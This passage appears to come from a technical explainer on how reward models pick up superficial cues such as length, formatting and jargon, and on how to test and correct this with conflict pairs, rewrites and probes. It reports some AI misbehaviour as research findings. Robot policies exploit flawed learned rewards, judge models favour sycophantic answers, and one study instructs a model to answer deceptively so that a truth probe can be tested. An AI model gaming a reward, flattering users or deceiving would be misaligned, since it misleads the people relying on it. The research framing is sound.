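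*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* uses a controlled experiment to measure how much correlation between factors in the training data harms a reward model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with ratings for several qualities, and generated labels from a reward of ¼ truthfulness plus ¾ instruction following. They varied the correlation between the two factors in the training pairs, then tested each reward model on new pairs with the same correlation and on new pairs with a negative correlation.

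| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

An ordinary held-out test would show accuracy falling by less than two points across these models, while accuracy on the reversed pairs falls by nearly seven. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would get by default. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat this as a problem of limited data, since every combination of the two factors still occurs. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues hold that a model can still rely on superficial factors even with unlimited data. Both can be right, because the outcome depends on whether the model can detect the relevant factors well enough to do without the superficial ones.

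### Causal confusion in simulated robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) documented this failure before most of the work on language models, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained small reward networks for three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. They knew the true reward for each task and used it to label 52,326 pairs of robot trajectories. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

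| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the learned reward scored its own failing policy above the successful one, so weak policy training cannot explain the failures. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Joint speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and spinning drove it far beyond the range in those data. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front in nearly all trajectories. The reward network therefore used the signed distance from spoon to mouth, which kept improving as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

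Tien and colleagues also found that removing features that had no effect on the true reward improved the reaching policy almost in proportion to the number removed. Adding noise to the labels made the policies much worse, even though test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%. In a separate comparison on the feeding task, hiding the food from the reward network cut the policy's success rate from 97% to 4%. The task was still feasible, since a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. Without this necessary factor, the reward network put more weight on others, including a joint angle irrelevant to feeding.

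These networks had two small hidden layers and read a short list of physical measurements, so the success rates are weak evidence about language models. But the experiments show that a superficial factor with a slight correlation can come to dominate once a policy can push it to extremes.

### Preferences inherited from the pretrained model

Reward models also start with biases that don't come from annotators. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading public reward models, some built on Google's Gemma 2 and the rest on Meta's Llama 3 family. Each model scored words from a psychological dictionary as answers to 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst. Some words concern agency, meaning individual goals ("success", "freedom"),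 and others communion, meaning relationships ("love", "friends").

When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), with the group averages about 0.4 standard deviations apart. The models differed in degree, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers.

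The ten models differ in training data as well as base model, so Christian and colleagues looked for the same difference in the underlying language models. They found it in the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assign to the words, both before and after instruction tuning. They then trained their own reward models from the two instruction-tuned versions, using identical data and settings, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and stayed roughly constant for the last two-thirds of training.

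In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs, it took roughly 100,000 to reduce the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models. Reward models built on Qwen2.5 3B leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's, and they still differed from both of the others at the largest data size. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed greatly after more than 630,000 pairs. However, that team had added a penalty to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, and this penalty may also have preserved the model's leanings.

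The gradient account may explain this. Few recorded choices are likely to depend on a contrast between freedom and love, so training rarely corrects how the model scores such words, and the base model's hidden states largely determine how the head's weights generalize to them. Christian and colleagues didn't test this mechanism. Their evidence comes from one-word answers, and the checkpoint curves from a single prompt, so the size of the effect on full-length responses is unknown. Still, an auditor who finds an unwanted reliance in a finished reward model should not assume that the preference data caused it. Training a second reward model on the same data from a different base model would help show whether it did.

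### Training methods that try to keep factors apart

Some methods change the network so that the score depends on only part of the hidden state. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* proposes CausalRM, which maps the hidden state h to two shorter vectors, one "causal" and one "non-causal". The reward head reads only the causal vector. A decoder must reconstruct h from both vectors, which keeps the mapping from losing information. A second head learns to predict the preferred response from the non-causal vector. The rest of the network receives the reversed gradient from this head, so it learns to make that prediction fail. KL penalties limit how much information each vector carries.

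In tests on Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters, CausalRM ranked 70.1% of mathematical solution pairs correctly, compared with 67.9% for a standard reward model. On unfamiliar mathematical datasets, CausalRM scored 85.6% and the standard model 83.0%. The gains on dialogue were similar. However, the standard model did better on MATH, the harder of the two familiar mathematical datasets, by 60.2% to 58.4%, and the two models were about level on SHP, a set of human preferences on which both scored only about 54%.

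A planted cue separated the models more clearly. Yang and colleagues, who developed CausalRM, added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses in the training data. At test time, the phrase was equally common in both. The planted cue lowered the standard model's accuracy on familiar dialogue data by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7 points. CausalRM's average score also varied less across length groups than the average scores of two methods designed specifically to remove length bias. The length result is weaker evidence of invariance because the comparison used existing answers rather than edited ones.

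It is also unclear why the method should exclude length, because the training objective doesn't specify which factors are superficial. If length predicts the labels, the reversed gradient drives it out of the non-causal vector, and only the information penalty discourages the causal vector from keeping it. The reversed gradient does help in practice, since removing it lowered the score on familiar data by 3.3 points in the planted-phrase test. But the name "causal" describes what the vector is meant to contain, so a user would still need to test its actual contents.

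Other methods leave the network alone and add training pairs that break the correlation. One useful kind is a tie, a pair of equally good responses that differ in a superficial factor. If the model scores one of them higher by m, the tie loss is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is smallest at m = 0. Its gradient is ½ tanh(m/2) times the difference between the responses' features. A tie with m = 2 thus has a factor of 0.38, while one with m = 0.2 has a factor of only 0.05. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, exploit this by training on the ties with the largest score gaps, and matched the reduction in spurious reliance from random selection with fewer ties. Their method does need a way to alter the superficial factor while leaving quality almost unchanged.

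*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces CROME, a framework that doesn't require a list of superficial factors. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make one of those qualities better or worse. Each rewrite forms a new preference pair with its original. CROME also creates ties by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful there, so whatever made one look better, including its length, should not raise its reward.

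With Gemma 2 9B as the base model and the Bradley–Terry loss, CROME scored 85.5% on RewardBench, compared with 79.1% for a standard reward model and 83.5% for RRM, an earlier augmentation method. Nearly all of its lead over RRM came from safety questions, where it scored 10.9 points higher. It scored 3.3 points lower than RRM on the difficult chat questions and 0.9 points lower on the ordinary ones. On reWordBench, which rewords or reformats test items without changing their meaning, a CROME model that compares both answers directly beat RRM on 21 of 23 transformations. Much of that advantage was present before the rewording, since the two models' accuracy fell by similar proportions from their scores on the original items, 19.8% for CROME and 21.5% for RRM.

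Srivastava and colleagues also prove that training on such rewrites can recover the true weights, with an error that increases only slowly as the number of superficial factors grows. The proof assumes that the rewrites are ideal and that changing a relevant factor does not change the superficial ones. In practice, a more complete answer is usually longer, and the paper allows for such effects when it discusses ties.

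Both kinds of method can remove too much. Lamparth and colleagues cite work in which balancing the data by length, or giving length its own reward head, reduced the correlation between length and score but lowered overall accuracy. These changes also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which annotators favoured the longer answer. Corrections made after training can increase the correlation instead of reducing it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports one that raised a reward model's length correlation from 0.37 to 0.44.

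### Checking the data before training

Much of this risk is visible in the preference data before anyone trains a model. The first step is to list the factors that annotators might respond to, such as accuracy, completeness, length, confidence, formatting and agreement with the user. Software can count words and headings, but people or a separate model must rate accuracy and tone. The list should also include properties of the prompts and annotators. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for example, annotators who judged helpfulness mostly wrote requests for assistance, while those who judged harmlessness wrote prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three reward models on data in which the type of prompt always matched the annotator's objective. When they tested the models on prompts of one type paired with the other objective, all three scored just under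 55%.

For each pair, the researcher then subtracts one response's value on each factor from the other's and correlates these differences across pairs. If the subtraction is always chosen minus rejected, the standard correlation formula subtracts the average difference, which removes part of the association. In the quality and length example, with no labelling errors, the formula would give 0.63 instead of 0.8. Entering each pair in both orders avoids this problem.

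Bradley–Terry training uses only within-pair differences, so they are the right quantity to check, but published datasets usually report correlations across single responses. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports such correlations for its own dataset and for its predecessor, *HelpSteer* (2023). Annotators rated every response on five attributes, and the table shows how strongly the helpfulness rating correlates with the other four ratings and with measured length.

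| Property of the response | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Wang and colleagues think the fall in the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness is good for training, because a model can learn from the data that longer answers are not much more helpful. Annotators agreed less about verbosity than about helpfulness, which would weaken any correlation with verbosity, but character count has no such noise and its correlation with helpfulness is also small. The 0.94 correlation between correctness and helpfulness is harder to interpret. Annotators may care about correctness above all, or they may rate an answer as correct because they found it helpful.

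Correlations across single responses can still miss a strong association within pairs. Suppose hard prompts get long, poor answers and easy prompts get short, good ones, but the longer of two answers to the same prompt tends to be better. If the two patterns are equally strong, length and quality have zero correlation across all responses, but their within-pair differences can have a correlation of 0.8. HelpSteer2 has two rated responses for each of its 10,681 prompts, so anyone who plans to train on it can compute the within-pair correlations directly.

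The next quantity to check is the number of conflict pairs. Counting them requires a judgment of quality that is independent of the preference label, such as a verified answer or an expert's review. If the label is used as the measure of quality, every case where an annotator chose a longer but worse answer will be counted as a pair in which length and quality agree. The absolute number matters as well as the share. In JudgmentBench's original comparisons, length and quality almost always agreed. At that rate, 10,000 pairs would contain only about 70 conflict pairs, and a modest number of labelling errors could cancel their influence.

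Variance inflation measures how much less precisely the data determine one factor's weight because it overlaps with the others. Regress the differences in that factor on the differences in all the others and take R², the share of variance that the regression explains. The inflation is

1 / (1 − R²).

With only two factors, R² is the squared correlation, so at a correlation of 0.9, estimating the weight as precisely as with uncorrelated factors would take about 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3 times as many pairs. The table lists this multiplier, the share of conflict pairs for Gaussian differences, and how many times slower gradient descent is at separating two equally scaled factors than at raising both weights together.

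| Correlation of differences | Share of conflict pairs | Variance inflation | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 2.8 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 5.3 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 50 | 199 |

When there are more than two factors, a table of pairwise correlations is not enough, because it can miss a factor that the others jointly determine. If length is the sum of two uncorrelated factors of equal variance, such as explanation and examples, it correlates at only 0.71 with each. But the two together predict length perfectly (R² = 1), so the data cannot determine a separate weight for length.

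When variance inflation is high, collecting pairs that break the pattern is far more efficient than collecting more pairs that follow it. If quality and length differences correlate at 0.9 in a dataset, replacing one pair in ten with a pair from a set where they correlate at −0.9 lowers the overall correlation to 0.72 and the variance inflation from 5.3 to 2.1. A developer would need about two and a half times as many of the original kind of pair to get the same precision.

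## Building held-out preference sets that pull factors apart

Developers usually test a reward model on preference pairs that they set aside at random before training. These pairs contain the same correlations as the training pairs, so a model that relies on length can do well on both. For example, the earlier score that gives quality and length equal weight ranks 90% of pairs correctly when the two correlate at 0.8. A second reward head that ignores length would also reach 90% if its estimate of quality contained just enough random error.

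| Reward head | All pairs | Better answer is longer (80% of pairs) | Better answer is shorter (20% of pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and length equally | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| Quality only, with random error | 90% | 92% | 80% |

The two heads look equally good on a random split, and only the conflict pairs in the last column reveal the problem with the first. A head that used only length would still get 80% on the random split, but it would get 0% on the conflict pairs.

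In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found a similar pattern in BERT, a small language model they trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, a sentence is more likely to follow if it shares many words with the first. BERT's accuracy was about 84% on ordinary held-out sentences but 52.4% on HANS, a test set designed to expose reliance on this shortcut. The 52.4% averages accuracy of more than 97% on items where the second sentence did follow and only 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three types of item where it didn't.

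### Four kinds of pairs

To build a more revealing set, a researcher starts with the factors that looked most strongly correlated in the preference data, and writes four kinds of pairs for each superficial one. For length and correctness, they look like this:

| Kind of pair | Example | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Long correct answer, short wrong answer | Accuracy |
| Conflict | Short correct answer, long wrong answer | Accuracy |
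| Quality alone | Correct and wrong answers of the same length | Accuracy |
| Length alone | Two equally correct answers, one longer | How often the model prefers the longer one, and how often people do |

For a reward model, score gaps are worth reporting alongside accuracy, because accuracy can miss entanglement. For example, a model might give four answers to the same question these scores: 0 for short and wrong, 1.0 for short and correct, 0.8 for long and wrong, and 2.4 for long and correct. It ranks both correct answers above both wrong ones, so its accuracy is perfect. But correctness adds 1.0 to the score of a short answer and 1.6 to the score of a long one, so length changes how much correctness counts.

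All versions of a prompt should go in the same split, since a model trained on one version has an advantage on the others. The held-out set should not be used for any decision about the model, including when to stop training and which checkpoint to release. It also should not be filtered by a model's mistakes. When Srivastava and colleagues made training pairs for CROME, they kept those on which a baseline reward model was uncertain or wrong. That is sensible for training, but a test set made this way would consist largely of the baseline's errors and would make any rival look better by comparison.

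### RM-Bench

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, applied most of this design to chat, code, mathematics and safety. They wanted answers that differ subtly in content, so in most of the set the same model, GPT-4o, wrote both. For chat, GPT-4o answered factual questions and then inserted an error into each answer, and people confirmed that the original was right and the altered version wrong. For code and mathematics, Liu and colleagues sampled several solutions and used automatic checks to find a correct and an incorrect one. (Part of the safety set is an exception, because an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers.)

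Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing the three correct versions with the three incorrect ones gives nine comparisons per prompt. Both answers have the same style in the three "normal" comparisons. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three "easy" comparisons, and the incorrect answer has it in the three "hard" ones, which are therefore conflict pairs.

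Correctness can have little effect on a reward model's score. For example, URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to a sentence explaining that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

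Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 models, including these five:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% | 70.0% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% | 63.5% |

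The Skywork model had the best average, but its accuracy on hard pairs was below the 50% expected from guessing, at 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. The models in the last two rows have similar averages but opposite biases. SOLAR, a chat model that Liu and colleagues used as a reward model, did better when the correct answer was the plainer one.

RM-Mistral-7B scored the short, correct mitochondria answer higher. A general bias against length is unlikely to explain this, since on RM-Bench the model usually scores the more elaborate answer higher, even when that answer is wrong.

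The same pairs can test whether a model designed to separate factors actually does. Nemotron-340B-Reward gives each answer separate scores for correctness and verbosity. Liu and colleagues plotted the two scores against each other and found that the correctness score clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in the safety set. In mathematics and code, right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

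The style control is imperfect. In chat, the detailed incorrect answers average 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351, so a model biased towards shorter answers still has an advantage on "normal" pairs. In mathematics, the averages are nearly equal, at 504 and 500. GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarising, which removes content as well as words.

Liu and colleagues also compared the test scores of four reward models with the results of policies that another group had already trained with them. Across mathematics, code and safety tasks, the correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench (p = 0.07) and 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51). This is some evidence that scores on conflict pairs predict training results, but the comparison covered only four reward models, and all the policies shared one base model and one training recipe.

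### Natural conflicts and rewrites

Researchers can also search existing preference data for conflict pairs instead of writing new answers. This avoids the traces a rewriter leaves in the text. But the two answers may differ in many ways, and voters' mistakes make up a larger share of the pairs found than of the full data. Suppose the better answer is longer in 800 of 1,000 pairs, and voters pick the worse answer in a random 20% of pairs. They will prefer the shorter answer in 320 pairs. The shorter answer is better in 160 of these, and the other 160 are voter mistakes, so a perfect judge of quality would score only 50% on this conflict set.

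This makes low scores on natural conflicts hard to interpret. *BiasReducer* reports that five reward models averaged 52.5% on RM-Bench's hard pairs and 32.8% on Arena-StyleConflict, a set of style conflicts from a public collection of human votes. Voting errors may explain part of the difference. They are unlikely to explain the lowest Arena score, 20.3% for RM-Mistral-7B, because in the example above a perfect judge would score that low only if voters chose at random.

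Controlled rewriting comes closer to changing one factor at a time. A language model rewrites an answer following an instruction such as "make this longer and change nothing else", and the preference model scores both versions. But rewriters also make unrequested changes, such as correcting spelling.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, remove much of this effect by rewriting twice. In one test, they measured whether beginning a film review with a vowel affects a reward model's score, which it presumably doesn't. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, and the score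 stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

For an answer y that starts out with the factor, the estimate is

effect = r(rewrite of the rewrite, factor restored) − r(first rewrite, factor removed).

Both texts have been through the rewriter, so the changes it tends to make affect both. Across the whole set of reviews, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

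The side effects cancel on average if they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if they add to the score independently of the factor. Rewriting for length may violate the first condition, because a rewriter may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one. The second condition rules out a form of score entanglement. If length raises the score more in polished text than in sloppy text, double rewriting measures only its effect in polished text. The effect may also differ between answers that start out long and those that start out short, so Reber and colleagues estimate the two separately.

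Results from double rewriting suggest that plain comparisons of long and short answers exaggerate length bias in several leading reward models. One of these models was developed to correct an earlier model's biases, including its preference for length. Its improvement looked smaller under double rewriting than under a plain comparison, and it may have started to penalise complexity. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

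### Comparing models with people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) used double rewrites to test five superficial factors: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They made 100 pairs per factor and collected three human votes on each pair. They tested four reward models, all trained on the same public preference data, and three general-purpose models acting as judges. A model's skew is the share of pairs in which it prefers the version with more of the factor. Its miscalibration is the share in which it disagrees with the human majority.

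Comparing the models' choices with human votes changes which biases look serious. The reward models scored the more structured answer higher 89.5% of the time, but people liked structure about as much, and miscalibration was lower for structure than for any other factor. The reward models favored the longer answer a modest 60.1% of the time, but people preferred it only 33.7% of the time. They favored the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, which is close to neutral but well above the human figure of 20.9%. The judges' weakness was sycophancy. They chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

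These length results also suggest that the bias is more than an artefact of plain comparisons, since it survived double rewriting.

The miscalibration figures are less reliable than the skews because the voters often disagreed. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement as 1 for a unanimous vote and two thirds for a two-to-one vote, so three people voting at random would average 75%. Agreement averaged 71.9% on the length pairs and 74.1% on the sycophancy pairs, so the majority vote on any one of these pairs is weak evidence of what people prefer. Much of the reward models' 40.6% miscalibration on sycophancy could therefore be noise in the votes. The overall human preference for shorter answers is better supported. The majority preferred the longer answer in 33.7% of the 89 length pairs with a clear majority, which is about three standard errors below one half.

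Some of the rewrites also changed more than the intended factor. In the paper's length example, the longer version of a sentence about exercise adds advice to do 30 minutes a day and a remark about cortisol. In its vagueness example, the vague answer is a list of labelled topics, so the models may have preferred it partly for its structure.

### Checking the rewrites and the answer key

Every rewrite needs a check that the intended factor changed and that the others, including quality, stayed the same. Software can compare lengths and count headings. The quality checker should not know which answer the designer expects to win. In Ravuru and Srivastava's rewriting system, for example, a second language model labels each rewritten item without seeing the intended label, and the system rejects any mismatch. A human reviewer then examined 100 accepted rewrites from two datasets, one on whether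 one sentence follows from another and one on toxic comments. The original label still held for 94, and the targeted feature was gone from 98. In one typical failure, the rewriter had softened "never" to "rarely". If 6% of the labels in a preference set were wrong, even a perfect model would score about 94%.

Published test sets need checking too. Ravuru and Srivastava searched RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, for surface cues that predict which answer is preferred. A language model first proposed patterns, such as "more than 300 words", and wrote each as a line of code without seeing the labels. They then ran the code on every answer. They counted a pattern as a cue only if it was associated with the label to a statistically significant degree in one part of the data and again in another.

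The table shows some of the cues. The last column follows from the odds ratios that Ravuru and Srivastava report.

| Subset | Cue | Outcome | With the cue | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 82% | 42% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 81% | 41% |
| Factuality | Markdown headings | Chosen | 47% | 24% |
| Math | The phrase "step by step" | Chosen | 50% | 21% |
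| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen | 89% | 24% |

A reward model that penalized long, bulleted answers would do well on Focus, and one that favored headings would have an advantage on Factuality. An average over the subsets would mix the two effects. The safety cue is less troubling, because the right response to a harmful request is often to decline, and apologies are normal in refusals. None of 95 candidate patterns passed in the subset that tests precise instruction-following.

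Ravuru and Srivastava describe the Focus result as evidence of the known format bias in reward models. That reading is doubtful because the bias they cite favors lists, and in Focus the answers with lists tend to be rejected. For a model with that bias, Focus works more like a conflict set. They also didn't test any reward models on these data, so the audit shows which cues are available but not which ones models use. Elsewhere in the paper, a cue with an odds ratio of 10 had no statistically significant effect on either of two classifiers, although with only 27 usable pairs the test could easily have missed an effect.

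### How many pairs are enough

If a model's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n independent pairs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 95% margin of three points either way at 75% accuracy,

n = 1.96² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.03² ≈ 800.

Each kind of pair needs this many, so four kinds need about 3,200. With 100 pairs, as in each of Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, the margin is about 8.5 points. Another comparison on the same prompt adds less information than one on a new prompt. If their outcomes correlate at 0.5, three comparisons on one prompt give about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. The formula's margin is therefore too small for a set like RM-Bench, and resampling whole prompts is a simple way to estimate the larger one.

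Fewer pairs are enough to detect a change between two checkpoints, provided that both score the same pairs. Suppose that between an earlier and a later checkpoint, 60 of 800 pairs turn from right to wrong and 30 turn from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 30/800, or 3.75 points. The pairs that didn't change say nothing about the direction of the shift, so the test uses only the 90 that did. If nothing had really changed, they would split about evenly, and

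z = (60 − 30) / √(60 + 30) ≈ 3.2.

A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1 time in 500. An analyst who treated the two accuracies, say 75% and 71.25%, as coming from separate sets of pairs would get z ≈ 1.7 and might dismiss the fall as noise.

The test becomes more informative when applied to each kind of pair. Imagine that the 800 pairs consist of 400 conflict pairs and 400 agreement pairs:

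| Kind of pair | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 50 | 5 | −11.25 points | −6.1 |
| Agreement | 10 | 25 | +3.75 points | +2.5 |
| All | 60 | 30 | −3.75 points | −3.2 |

The model improved where length points to the right answer and got worse where it doesn't, which suggests that it now relies more on length. If accuracy had fallen in both rows, a weaker ability to judge quality would be the more likely explanation. Testing many cells raises the chance of a false alarm, so the threshold should be stricter. With nine cells, as in RM-Bench, dividing the usual 5% significance level by nine requires a z of about 2.8 in either direction.

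### When a test set goes stale

A test set can become less reliable when developers use it to choose between models, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a developer has 20 reward models, each with a true accuracy of 75%, and keeps the one that scores best on an 800-pair set. If their errors are independent, the winner's score will be about 2.9 percentage points too high on average. The inflation would be smaller for checkpoints from a single training run, because they make similar errors, but it grows as developers reuse the set.

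Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models on new pairs in which the rejected answer had more of a superficial factor, such as vagueness or jargon. GPT-4o made these pairs with the same rewriting instructions as the test pairs. After fine-tuning, the models' preference for vague answers fell by 29.8 points and their preference for jargon by 25.8. Some of this improvement may be specific to GPT-4o's way of writing vaguely or technically, and a test with another rewriter would help show how much.

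In the same experiment, fine-tuning appeared to overcorrect for structure and sycophancy. Beforehand, the models had favored structure about as much as people did, and sycophancy somewhat less. Afterwards, miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy. Both increases are well within the margin of error for 100 pairs, and the published intervals treat the before and after results as separate samples, although both came from the same pairs. Average RewardBench scores barely changed for any of the five factors, so a developer who watched only that benchmark would have missed even the large changes in jargon and vagueness.

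High scores on an established benchmark can also depend on details of its wording. All the top models on RewardBench proved brittle on the altered items of *reWordBench* (2025). The results in *BiasReducer* may be another case. A newer Skywork model and InternLM2-7B looked about equally resistant to style on RM-Bench's hard pairs, scoring 60.0% and 58.3%, but they scored 22.9% and 50.7% on Arena-StyleConflict. This gap could come from tuning towards RM-Bench-like pairs or from differences between the two benchmarks in the kinds of prompts and answers, and nobody has tested which.

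To check for staleness, a developer can build a second set by the same procedure, with new prompts and a different rewriter, and score the model on both. With 800 pairs in each set and accuracy near 75%, a gap of more than about 4 points is unlikely to be chance. A higher score on the old set suggests that it has gone stale, unless the new pairs are harder. Scoring an older model that predates the first set helps to distinguish the two explanations, because harder pairs should lower its score too. Even a fresh set cannot cover everything that a policy optimised against the model may write.

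## Fitting linear probes and testing whether the score uses what they find

Held-out pairs show how a reward model's score responds to a factor, but not what its hidden states contain. If a model gives right and wrong answers similar scores, its hidden states may contain no information about correctness, or they may contain it but the reward head gives it no weight. Retraining the head would help only in the second case. A probe can distinguish these cases because it predicts the factor directly from the hidden state, without using the reward head.

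*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for analysing neural networks, writes a linear probe as

ŷ = g(W · h + b),

where h is the hidden state, W and b are fitted numbers, and g turns the result into a predicted label, such as "hedged" or "direct". High accuracy on new examples shows that h contains the information. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, since the information may be missing or the probe may be too simple to find it.

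### Fitting the probe

The raw material is a set of controlled pairs, in which two answers to the same prompt differ in one factor. For hedging, one answer might be "The answer is 12" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". The researcher runs both through the reward model and saves the top-layer hidden state at the last token of each, which is the vector that the reward head multiplies by w. (Software often pads short texts with blank tokens, so it is worth checking that the saved state belongs to the last real one.)

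The simplest probe is the difference of means:

p = (mean of h over hedged answers) − (mean of h over direct answers), scaled to length one.

The product p · h then measures how hedged an answer is. Logistic regression, the usual alternative, finds the direction that best separates the two groups. It is more flexible but overfits more easily. With 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 training examples perfectly, even with random labels, so only accuracy on new prompts is a meaningful test of the probe.

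A probe fitted on entangled data can pick up the wrong factor. Suppose a researcher fits a length probe on ordinary answers, where the long ones are one unit longer than the short ones and also 0.8 units more correct. If the two factors have directions at right angles, the difference of means measures length + 0.8 × correctness, up to scale. When one new answer is half a unit shorter than another but one unit more correct, its reading is higher by −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, so the probe labels the shorter answer as the longer one. The probe would still look accurate on ordinary held-out answers, because the mistake appears only on pairs that break the correlation, such as short correct answers paired with long wrong ones. As another check, *BiasReducer* estimates the direction once from natural differences between answers and once from controlled rewrites, and tests whether the two estimates agree.

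Probe accuracy also needs baselines. Fitting the same probe to the language model that the reward model started from shows whether preference training added the information or preserved it. To test for leaks with shuffled labels, the researcher gives each prompt a random label, uses it for every answer to that prompt, and refits the probe. If accuracy on the test set stays above chance, some prompts are probably in both the training and test sets.

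A text-only baseline is a classifier that uses simple measurements of the text, such as word count and common phrases, and nothing from the reward model. If it identifies correct answers as well as the probe does, the probe may be detecting length rather than correctness. Searching for the words "not entirely sure" would classify every hedging pair correctly, so a perfect probe score on those pairs doesn't show that the probe detects anything beyond that phrase.

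### Readable but unused

A linear probe can recover a factor perfectly even if that factor has no effect on the score, as when the reward head gives no weight to length.

For a linear head on the top layer, the average score gap between hedged and direct answers is exactly w · d, where d is the difference of means before scaling. The scores of the same pairs therefore already show the average effect of hedging, without a probe. The probe adds evidence about factors that the head doesn't use, and it gives the researcher a direction to remove and test on other data. Any factor that shifts the average score must also be at least weakly readable at the top layer, since the score is itself a linear reading of h.

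Neither shortcut works in earlier layers or in a judge model, where a lot of computation separates the hidden state from the verdict. Researchers there have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with a truth probe on the chat model Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to judge factual statements deceptively. They broke its hidden states into thousands of learned features and ranked the features twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's True or False answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for 16 random ones. The probe-only features had almost five times as much effect on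 the probe's own reading as the shared ones.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. It found that in the final layers, a probe could accurately read the count from the parts of the network's state that correspond to the objects, but changing those parts did not alter the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same parts influenced the answer even though the probe could barely read the count from them.

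### MRMBench and its baselines

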